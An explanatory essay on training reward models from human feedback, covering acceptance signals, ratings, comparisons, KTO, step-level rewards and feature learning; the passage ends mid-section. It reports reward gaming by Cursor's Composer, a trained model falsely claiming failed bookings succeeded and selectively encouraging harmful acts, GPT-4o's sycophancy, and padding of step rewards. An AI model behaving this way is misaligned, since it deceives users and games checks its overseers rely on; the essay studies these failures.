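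Acceptance is a poor measure of how useful a suggestion is. Under the rule above, a closing bracket that programmers accept 95% of the time gets an average reward of 0.70, while a whole function accepted 40% of the time gets 0.15. Cursor's real reward also takes size into account. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that its Copilot assistant was originally optimised for acceptance, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. Rewarding length can lead a model to pad its code with comments, as an early version of GitHub's new model did.

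Even the definition of a rejection is somewhat arbitrary. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A suggestion that the programmer accepts after checking the code for 11 seconds therefore still counts as rejected.

### Bad work that nobody corrects

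In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. It gives no margins of error, and both measures are close to the user reactions that Composer was trained on.

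Composer learned to exploit its reward in two ways. It sometimes has to call tools, for example to read a file, and the engineers at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never earned a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The engineers changed the reward after they noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits.

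A writing assistant could learn something similar from people who give up. Suppose users leave 60 of 100 drafts unchanged because they are good, change 5 words in each of another 25, and abandon 15 that would have needed 40 changes each. On average, a draft needs 7.25 words changed. If the software records the abandoned drafts as unedited, the recorded average is only 1.25, and a model could reduce it to zero by making the 25 flawed drafts so bad that users abandon them too.

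Checking whether people use the text solves this problem, and Cursor and GitHub do this by measuring what stays in the code. But a bug that nobody has noticed also stays in the code. The simulated users in the email experiments never gave up on a draft, so those experiments can't show how much abandonment would distort the results.

### Complaints, thanks and second attempts

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts users' follow-up messages into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out that the answer is wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. The researchers labelled 34 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of them, and nearly every user message from the fifth on did too,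 though praise was rare. Every conversation in the sample had at least two user messages, so it leaves out people who quit after one bad answer.

Software finds these messages much less reliably than people do. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, missed almost two thirds of the feedback in fully labelled conversations, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Labelling every message as feedback would have been more accurate. Newer models may well do better, but they would still face ambiguous messages. If Tom asks "And who else is coming?", Liu and colleagues' scheme could count this as a complaint about missing information. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on follow-up messages, instead treats relevant follow-up questions as a sign of interest and therefore mildly positive.

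Clear praise and complaints can mislead too. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for harmful answers they had tricked it into giving. In *WildReward*, users complained when a model correctly refused a request. Correcting the labels based on those complaints made its reward model noticeably better on safety tests, even though there were few such labels.

### Does training on replies help?

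Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints can improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write better versions of answers that had drawn negative feedback, giving it the user's complaint in one setup and only the original request in the other. They then fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers.

Using the complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered scores in all four, in one case from 52 to 32. The researchers suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench's requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

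*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. If an engineer pairs the vegan recipe with the original request in the training data, the model could learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model sort real feedback, and it judged that only 48% of it should apply to all users who ask the same question.

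They nevertheless argue that feedback is more useful than Liu and colleagues' results suggest. In one experiment, they inserted errors into good answers and asked models to improve the answers, with or without feedback. Qwen3-8B, a small model, fixed 49% of the errors without feedback, 60% when the feedback said only that something was wrong, 66% when it identified the problem and 81% when it explained the solution. Real complaints raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B fixed from 26% to 53%, and the share that the larger Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 70% to 89%.

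Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger language model to judge which of two revisions was better. When the feedback was a real complaint and only the revision based on it had solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision in just 34% of the pairs written by Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those written by Qwen3-8B. The remaining pairs include ties as well as wrong choices. The judge seemed to favour changes in style, and it did worse on errors that a similar model couldn't fix alone. Evaluations that rely on such judges will underestimate what feedback contributes.

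This criticism is plausible for one of Liu and colleagues' tests, in which a reward model compared the two kinds of rewritten answer. It explains the WildBench results less convincingly. A language model scored those too, but the test requests included no user complaints, so it had no particular correction to miss.

The evidence from real complaints is also weaker than that from inserted errors. Another language model checked each revision against the complaint to decide whether the problem had been solved. It agreed well with human annotators on the inserted errors (kappa 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train a model. They showed that a complaint helps repair the answer it refers to, which is easier than improving the answers other people will get.

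*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from training with a method that rewrites answers according to users' follow-up messages. The method also infers a persona for each user, which could help keep one user's preference, such as for vegan recipes, from affecting answers to others. On a test based on WildChat, the best version had a win rate of 54.9% overall, with 60.3% on opening messages and 52.6% on later ones.

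## When do ratings and thumbs-up serve better or worse than comparisons?

A rating is a score that a person gives to one output without comparing it with another. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating that takes one click, which is less work than writing a sentence of complaint. Longer scales run from 1 to 5, 1 to 7 or 1 to 10. A rating usually covers the whole output, but people can also rate single parts or attributes.

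### Three ways to learn from a score

The most direct method is regression, which trains the reward model to predict the number itself. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescale scores of 1 to 7 to a value a between 0 and 1, then minimise

$$\big(\sigma(R(x,y)) - a\big)^2, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here R(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and σ maps it to the same range as a. Regression treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. That is wrong for a rater who gives 7 to every answer without an obvious mistake, because those answers may range from acceptable to excellent.

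Ordinal regression uses only the order of the scores. Baur and colleagues assume that a person's impression of a trajectory is its reward plus some random error. The person gives score k if the impression falls between two cutpoints, ψ_{k−1} and ψ_k, which happens with probability

$$P(k \mid R) = \sigma(\psi_k - R(\xi)) - \sigma(\psi_{k-1} - R(\xi))$$

The lowest cutpoint is minus infinity and the highest is plus infinity. Engineers can fit the others along with the reward function, and they don't have to be evenly spaced. Statisticians call this the ordered logit model.

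Suppose the owner of the rug robot rates runs as bad, okay or good, with cutpoints at 0 and 3. The robot goes around the rug, and the owner rates the run okay. Under hypothesis B, in which crossing the rug has a reward of −5, the run is worth 2, so this rating has probability σ(3 − 2) − σ(0 − 2) = 0.731 − 0.119 = 0.612. Under C, in which the goal is also worthless, the run is worth −6 and the probability is 0.002. If the robot started with even odds on B and C, its probability for B is now above 99%. Comparisons between the two paths could not have distinguished B from C, however many the owner made.

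However, the robot has to know the cutpoints. An owner under C who is easier to please, with cutpoints at −8 and −5, would give both paths the same ratings as the stricter owner under B. To tell these owners apart, the robot would have to ask for a rating of standing still, and a comparison with standing still would work just as well.

Binary approval has a single cutpoint, so the formula becomes

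$$P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid R) = \sigma(R(\xi) - \psi)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the person's own standard, ψ, in place of the second trajectory. A thumbs-up is therefore also a comparison, but with a standard that nobody else can observe.

### What people gain by rating

White, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons give no overall sense of quality. Someone who sees two terrible runs can only pick the less terrible one, so the system doesn't learn how far its behavior is from what the person wants. A rating also requires only one run, and ratings on a scale with several levels indicate how much better one run is than another.

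Their method sorts the rated clips by predicted total reward and sets the class boundaries so that each class holds as many clips as the person put there. If the owner calls 70 of 100 clips bad, the 70 with the lowest predicted reward make up the bad class. This adjusts for a strict rater, as long as one person rates everything. The probability of class i is then

$$Q_i = \frac{\exp\big(-k(\tilde R - b_i)(\tilde R - b_{i+1})\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-k(\tilde R - b_j)(\tilde R - b_{j+1})\big)}$$

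where R̃ is the predicted reward rescaled to between 0 and 1, b_i and b_{i+1} are the boundaries of the class, and a larger k means a more consistent rater.

White and colleagues asked 20 people to teach simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs. The robots learned about as well or better from ratings, and participants found rating less demanding, though they liked the two methods equally. They gave 14 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons, but because each comparison covers two clips, they got through more clips by comparing. No task had more than seven participants, and these trials didn't test whether a finer scale would help. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated clips on scales with two to eight levels, and those with three to seven worked best.

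Several later papers try to improve on this method:

- *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that the training loss ignores the order of the classes, although a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. This seems overstated. With five equal classes and k at 30, mistaking a "good" clip for a "very good" one costs about 1.5, while mistaking it for a "bad" one costs about 5.3.
- *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) points out that the loss pulls all clips in a class toward its midpoint. The formula does this in the middle classes, so a barely good run and an excellent one can end up with similar rewards. The paper's own method uses a differentiable form of ranking instead.
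- *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the rated clips to train the policy as well, on the grounds that a good policy should stay further from badly rated behaviour than from well-rated behaviour.

White and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't try to distinguish between runs with the same rating. They suggest starting with ratings, which quickly give a rough picture, and then refining it with comparisons.

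### Whose 5 is it?

Suppose Ana gives good emails a 4 and poor ones a 2, while Ben gives good emails a 7 and poor ones a 5. If Ana rates the good email and Ben rates the poor one, a reward model fit to these scores by regression will score the poor email higher. An engineer can reduce this error by subtracting each rater's average score, but that requires many ratings per person, and most chatbot users leave few or none.

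One person's rating scale can also shift. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) reports that ratings depend on the rater's mood, the reference points they are given and the delay between experiencing something and rating it. White and colleagues write that fatigue also affects ratings, and note that most clips may end up in the same rating class as training goes on.

Ratings tend to bunch at the top of the scale. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of the answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, scored above 4 out of 7, and many got a 7. When two answers get a 7, the ratings can't show which is better.

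Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers and checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison. The ratings and comparisons disagreed in 59% of 500 pairs judged by people and in 58% of 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5. Most of the human disagreements involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. The two formats favored different answers in only 14% of the human pairs.

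Much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons may be ordinary disagreement between people. The researchers found that different people's comparisons agreed 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one of the two judgements was a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. So changing the format may matter no more than changing the annotator. Even one person's ratings and rankings can conflict, though. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) describes this among reviewers on a panel and fits a joint statistical model that allows for it.

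Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both made by GPT-3.5, and had each model pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model gained 11.2 percentage points over unselected answers and the rating-trained model gained 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-trained model gained about 4 points and the rating-trained model about 5. A test that uses comparisons may therefore favour training on comparisons. The comparison data was also larger and cost $600 to collect, against $150 for the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show which format is better for the money.

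### When a comparison is worth many ratings

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) concludes that producing a fine-grained ranking takes far fewer comparisons than ratings when the raters' cutpoints are unknown. For example, suppose two answers have qualities of 0.61 and 0.62, and each rater gives a thumbs-up to anything above a private cutpoint, with the cutpoints spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only one rater in 100 has a cutpoint between the two answers and so rates them differently, whereas a single careful comparison would settle their order. But if the qualities were 0.2 and 0.8, 60 raters in 100 would rate them differently.

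Ratings are therefore most useful for coarse sorting. Even a perfect judge may need at least 525 comparisons to put 100 answers in exact order, but 100 ratings are enough to sort them into rough piles, which is all an engineer needs to discard the worst ones. The paper also recommends asking questions that distinguish between answers in the range where most of them fall. If nearly all the answers are decent, "Is this better than good?" is more useful than "Is this better than average?"

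This result applies to scales with a few levels. According to the paper, Wang and Shah had earlier found cases where continuous scores do better than comparisons.

### Comparisons with a degree

A graded comparison records whether one option is much better, slightly better or about the same. The ordered logit model works here too, with the difference between the two rewards in place of a single reward. Suppose the robot's owner can give five answers, from "much worse" to "much better", with cutpoints at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The reward for going around the rug is 3 higher than for crossing it under B, and 2 lower under A, in which the rug is harmless. The owner then calls going around "much better" with probability 0.731 under B and 0.018 under A, so this answer is about 41 times as likely under B. A plain preference for going around is only 8 times as likely under B as under A.

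Graded comparisons keep the main advantage of ordinary ones, because a rater's general leniency cancels out. But raters may still disagree about what "much better" means, and the grade doesn't show whether both options were good or both were bad. Some methods also let raters call two runs equal, but White and colleagues object that this leaves no way to say whether both were good or both were poor.

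### Learning from thumbs without pairs

For most companies, the choice between formats also depends on what feedback users give for free. A chatbot's users rarely see two answers to the same question, so there is usually no second answer to compare with the one that got a thumbs-up. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs such pairs, so it can't use that feedback.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a way to train a language model on single answers labelled good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The method first measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began:

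$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the original. The loss is the average of λ_y − v over all the labelled answers, where

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \, \sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U \, \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model has moved overall from the original. It prevents the model from reducing the loss on good answers through changes that also make unrelated text more probable, because such changes raise z₀ as well as r. In this formula, β is a training setting that controls how quickly the value levels off, not a measure of human rationality. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between the numbers of good and bad answers. If there are ten bad answers for every good one,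 Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good ones 10 to 15 times the weight.

Examples far from the reference point have little influence on training. With β at 0.1, an answer whose r lies 30 above or below z₀ has less than a fifth of the influence of one at z₀. This protects the model from mislabelled answers, but the model may also learn too little from correct examples that are hard.

In 2024, KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, did about as well as DPO, which learns from comparisons, or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 40.0 with DPO and 53.5 with KTO, and it still scored 50.0 when KTO saw only one answer from each pair. On two other tests, the two methods differed by less than a point. For one model, KTO also beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers from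 KTO's training data.

The researchers made most of these good and bad labels by splitting compared pairs, labelling the winner good and the loser bad even if both were excellent. The experiments therefore show that training doesn't need pairs, but not that clicks from ordinary users are as reliable as paid annotators' comparisons. Researchers have since applied the method elsewhere, including to factual accuracy in reasoning models (*MR-Align*, 2025), diffusion language models (*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, 2025) and code (*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, 2026).

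### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings occurred at OpenAI. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

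OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

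OpenAI blamed the thumbs signal only in part. In what it called an early assessment, it wrote that the feedback had "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. OpenAI had put more weight on user reactions in a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not report a test in either statement that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the signal mattered.

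Thumbs ratings may also have made the problem harder to catch. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users and looked at measures that included their thumbs ratings. Learning to win approval can make a model sycophantic, and it also helps the model do well on such a test. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it.

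### When approval is the main reward

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. They repeatedly applied KTO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, using feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user who couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence approved of answers that encouraged them, and the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds.

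Most real people would presumably not reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users approving of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would barely show in a test that averages approval over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish this model from the original.

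The attempted remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

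Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote their instructions so that some would reward bad behaviour. The experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit such users, but not how many real users are like this. Paid annotators can be misled too, whether they rate or compare. But a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves before they rate an answer, which lets a model learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users.

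## Does it help to say which part was good or bad?

A thumbs-down applies to the whole answer, even if most of it was fine. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about South Africa's president and gets ten sentences back. Nine are true, but one gives the wrong year for his election. The person scores the answer 2 out of 10. If an answer is worth the sum of what its sentences are worth, the score gives one equation with ten unknowns:

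$$s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{10} = 2$$

Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem: which part of a long behaviour is responsible for its score?

Suppose each sentence in a ten-sentence answer has a 10% chance of being false, and the person gives a thumbs-down whenever at least one is. A thumbs-down then raises the probability that any particular sentence is false from 10% to only 15%. A reward model can still identify the mistake, because it will appear in other answers that also score badly, but this takes many ratings. If the person marks the false sentence, the model can identify the mistake from a single answer.

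The mark is weaker evidence about the other nine sentences. If the person notices only half of all errors, each unmarked sentence still has a 5% chance of being false. If they stopped reading at the mark, the sentences after it are as likely to be false as they were before. The mark also doesn't show how bad the error is, so a wrong year and a wrong dose of medicine may get the same mark.

### Good and bad stretches of a path

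In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), a robot proposes a path and asks an expert to divide it into good and bad segments. The expert marks the points where the quality changes, and every move in a segment gets that segment's label. In small grid worlds, a path of eight moves needed two marks on average.

A good label on a move has the same likelihood as a demonstration of that move, and a bad label has the remaining probability:

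$$P(\text{bad} \mid R) = 1 - P(\text{good} \mid R)$$

Good labels usually provide more information than bad ones. If the robot can move in four directions and only one is best, a good label identifies it (2 bits), while a bad label rules out one of the four (0.4 bits). The demonstration formula fits these labels only roughly, because it gives the probability of choosing a move, not of approving it. When two moves are equally good, an expert would approve both, but the formula gives each at most a 50% chance of a good label.

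The robot picked the path whose labels it expected to change its beliefs most. Across 100 grid worlds, this worked much better than showing random paths. A rival method that asked for demonstrations in eight uncertain states per round learned faster at first, but the gap had nearly closed after 12 rounds. The critiques did better when measured by effort instead of rounds. However, Cui and Niekum counted each mark as the same effort as one demonstrated move, and didn't count the time spent watching the path. The expert was also a program that knew the best policy. The 2019 paper *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that its own method learned less per path but ran much faster.

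Real people may put the marks in different places than the formula would. Suppose the robot walks across the rug, and its owner marks the whole crossing as bad. According to the formula, only the step onto the rug was a mistake, since from the middle of the rug the best move may well be to keep going. The robot would then learn from the later marks that it should have turned back, which the owner never meant. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) also points out that people need an interface that shows the finished path and lets them mark it. Its own method needs only a button that they press while the robot is moving.

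### Errors in text

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to check a model's answers against source passages and mark every stretch that contained an error. The workers sorted these stretches into two categories, (1) irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and (2) factually wrong or unverifiable. Missing information has no location in an answer, so they judged completeness for the whole answer.

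Two workers rarely marked exactly the same stretch of text, so the researchers used larger units, on which they agreed more often. Workers agreed 83% of the time on whether a clause was irrelevant and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. These are raw percentages, so they partly reflect how often both workers marked nothing.

A separate reward model learned to predict each kind of error. The first gives every clause a score a of +1 or −1 for relevance, the second gives every sentence a score b of +1 or −1 for accuracy, and the third gives the whole answer a completeness score c. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the total reward is

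$$0.3 \sum_i a_i + 0.5 \sum_j b_j + 0.3 \, c$$

During reinforcement learning, the model receives each part of this reward at the end of the clause or sentence being scored. In the president example, nine sentences each get +0.5 for accuracy, and the one with the wrong year gets −0.5.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of location in a separate experiment. They trained GPT-2, an old language model, to continue prompts without becoming toxic. The reward came from an existing classifier that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward for the finished text, equal to 1 minus its toxicity. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity before it minus the toxicity after it. These rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two versions differed mainly in when the reward arrived. The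 average toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. This is good evidence that location helps, although the texts were at most 48 tokens long and the same classifier supplied both the reward and the test score.

The evidence from human labels is less clear. The same workers also gave pairwise preferences, which took them about as long, six minutes per question. When people judged answers to 200 test questions, they preferred the model trained on marked errors in 30.5% of cases (61 wins) and the model trained on preferences in 24.5% (49 wins), a difference that could easily be chance. The model trained on marked errors had a more convincing advantage in completeness (39 wins against 19), and its answers contained fewer factual errors. But the preference-trained reward model predicted people's choices only 57%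 of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so the finer labels may have done better partly because that reward model was so weak.

### Regions and qualities of an image

In 2023, Youwei Liang and colleagues had annotators mark the regions of generated images that looked wrong and the words in the prompt that the image didn't match. They trained a network to predict these marks as a heat map, which can be used to select the parts of an image to repaint. Marking words also partly solves the problem of omissions. If the prompt asks for an owl and the image doesn't include one, annotators have no region to mark, but they can mark the word "owl" in the prompt.

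In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested attributes instead of locations. They used twelve, such as whether an image looked distorted or matched the verbs in the prompt. People had rated about 5,000 generated images from 1 to 4. One reward model learned directly from these ratings. Another first learned to predict the attributes, then learned to combine them to predict the same ratings.

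The plain ratings gave the better reward model, even before counting the cost of the extra labels. This is surprising because the second model had all the information the first one had, plus the attributes. It probably did worse because it could use an image only through the twelve attribute scores, which left out everything else people cared about. The scores also came from AI models instead of people and may have been wrong.

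When Collins and colleagues had people compare images that the two reward models had picked, the difference disappeared. People preferred each model's choice about a quarter of the time and were unsure the other half of the time. They were even less sure about most individual qualities, and in 98.6% of cases they could not decide which image was funnier. Judging all eight qualities took about 186 seconds in total, compared with 53 seconds for an overall judgement.

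In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule based on three known attributes. This time, labels for those three attributes beat overall scores, while labels for other attributes did much worse. Finer feedback can therefore help, but only if the engineer asks about the attributes that matter, and these are usually unknown when the ratings come from real people.

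### Steps of reasoning

Mathematical solutions are easier to divide up, because a language model can write one step per line. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid step that was a poor idea.

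Labellers marked each solution only up to the first wrong step. This kept the work comparable to judging the whole solution, because someone without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. The researchers also chose solutions with wrong final answers that their current reward model rated highly, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in them. In simulations, this strategy was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random solutions.

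The resulting process reward model predicts the probability p that each step is correct. The score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

The solutions selected by this score were right for 78.2% of 500 difficult problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the score picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The outcome model had learned from a different and much larger set of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions. Process supervision again did better, but the labels came from the large reward model, so this comparison did not account for human disagreement.

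These experiments tested how well a reward model selects finished solutions, and did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had found that process and outcome supervision led to similar final accuracy on primary-school mathematics. However, process supervision reduced the number of right answers reached through wrong reasoning, which matters if people want to rely on the reasoning itself.

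Papers also differ on how to label the steps after a mistake. Suppose step 4 of a solution is wrong, step 5 correctly doubles the wrong number, and step 6 notices the mistake and fixes it. Lightman and colleagues leave steps 5 and 6 unlabelled. *AutoPRM* (2024) counts both as incorrect because they come after the first significant error. The benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025) counts step 5 as incorrect because it relies on the wrong number from step 4. The labelling guide in *VersaPRM* (2025) allows step 6 to count as good because it fixes the mistake. A reward model trained under the *AutoPRM* rule could discourage a language model from correcting its own mistakes.

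*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) handles uncertainty more carefully. A proof step stays "open", counted as neither approved nor flawed, until the verifier can confirm it or point to a specific flaw.

### How to earn rewards with easy steps

Step rewards create a new way to cheat, which is to pad the solution with easy steps. Suppose a policy earns the probability p for each step and the rewards add up. Ten real steps with p at 0.9 earn 9. If the policy adds five lines that only restate the question, each with p at 0.99, it earns 13.95 but gets no closer to the answer.

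The formula for marked errors creates the same incentive, because every true sentence earns another 0.5. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became about 76% longer and filled with text copied from the source passages. The completeness reward also favours long answers, so the accuracy reward may not be the only cause.

Multiplying the probabilities removes the incentive to pad, because another step can only lower the score. If p is 0.9 for each step, ten steps score 0.35, and the five extra lines reduce this to 0.33. But a policy could raise the score to 0.81 by packing the same work into two long steps, if the reward model still gave each of them 0.9. Using the lowest p as the score also avoids rewarding padding, but it ignores every step except the weakest.

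Another option is to reward the change in the estimated chance of success, much as the toxicity experiment rewarded the change in toxicity. A line that restates the question doesn't change that chance, so it gets no reward. Labels can also help. *VersaPRM*, for example, has a separate category for steps that are correct but redundant.

None of these remedies protects against errors in the reward model itself. According to *VeriGate* (2026), policies trained directly on process reward models can exploit systematic flaws in them without reasoning any better. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three mistakes by step verifiers: accepting a wrong step, rejecting a right one, and detecting an error in a solution but attributing it to the wrong step. The last is particularly bad for training because it penalises a sound step and rewards the faulty one.

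### Where step rewards stand in 2026

For mathematics and code, engineers often have a simpler alternative, a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. A policy can't exploit such a program the way it can exploit a learned reward model, although it may still reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models reintroduce two problems that checking the final answer had removed, because they are opaque and can be gamed. When DeepSeek described its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It found steps hard to define outside mathematics, good labels hard to obtain at scale, and reward hacking hard to avoid.

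Process reward models also struggle with unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that they typically fail on problems harder than those in two standard mathematics datasets, and that language models prompted to criticise each step do better. Newer reward models often write out their reasoning before they judge a step.

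Human labels are no longer the main source of training data for scoring individual steps. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the most common replacement, in which a language model completes a partial solution many times. If six of eight attempts from step 3 reach the right answer, step 3 gets a score of 0.75. This needs an answer key but no human annotators. However, the score measures how often the model succeeds from that point, not whether the step is right. A wrong step can score well if the model usually recovers, and a correct step in a very hard problem can score zero.

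Other methods, such as *STRIDE* (2026), train a verifier to turn the final result into written comments on each step. Some use formal verification software to label the steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned verifier with contracts, which are fixed checks on each part of a program. These checks can test a step's form more easily than its purpose, so a pointless step may pass.

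Step rewards remain attractive where the final result is weak evidence of whether the steps were sound. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies them to systems that look up documents before answering, where a step can be logical but unsupported by the document it cites. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes a similar use for AI agents, which can get feedback on individual tool calls. But it is often unclear whether a single action was right until the task is over, so engineers estimate its value from the outcome and face the credit-assignment problem again. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biological protocols, where testing the final result would mean running the experiment.

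## Can people teach which features matter?

The experiment with rated images showed that asking about separate qualities helps only if the engineer picks the right ones. Robotics researchers face the same problem when they write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$R(\xi) = w_1 \Phi_1(\xi) + w_2 \Phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_n \Phi_n(\xi)$$

Here Φ_i(ξ) is feature i added up over the trajectory ξ, and w_i is its weight. The robot must learn which features belong in the weighted sum and what their weights are. Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections give only indirect evidence about both. People can also name the features, demonstrate them or write them down.

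### Which feature decided?

Suppose a robot can carry a mug along two paths across a table with a laptop on it, and its owner prefers the path that stays both further from the laptop and lower over the table. If the paths differ by 1 in each feature, an owner who cares only about the laptop (weights 2 and 0) and one who cares only about height (weights 0 and 2) would both choose this path with a probability of 0.88. A robot that considered the two owners equally likely before the choice should therefore still consider them equally likely afterward.

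Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a second question: which feature was most responsible for the choice? They assume that the person names feature f with probability

$$P(f \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, w_f \, |\Delta\Phi_f|)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta \, w_i \, |\Delta\Phi_i|)}$$

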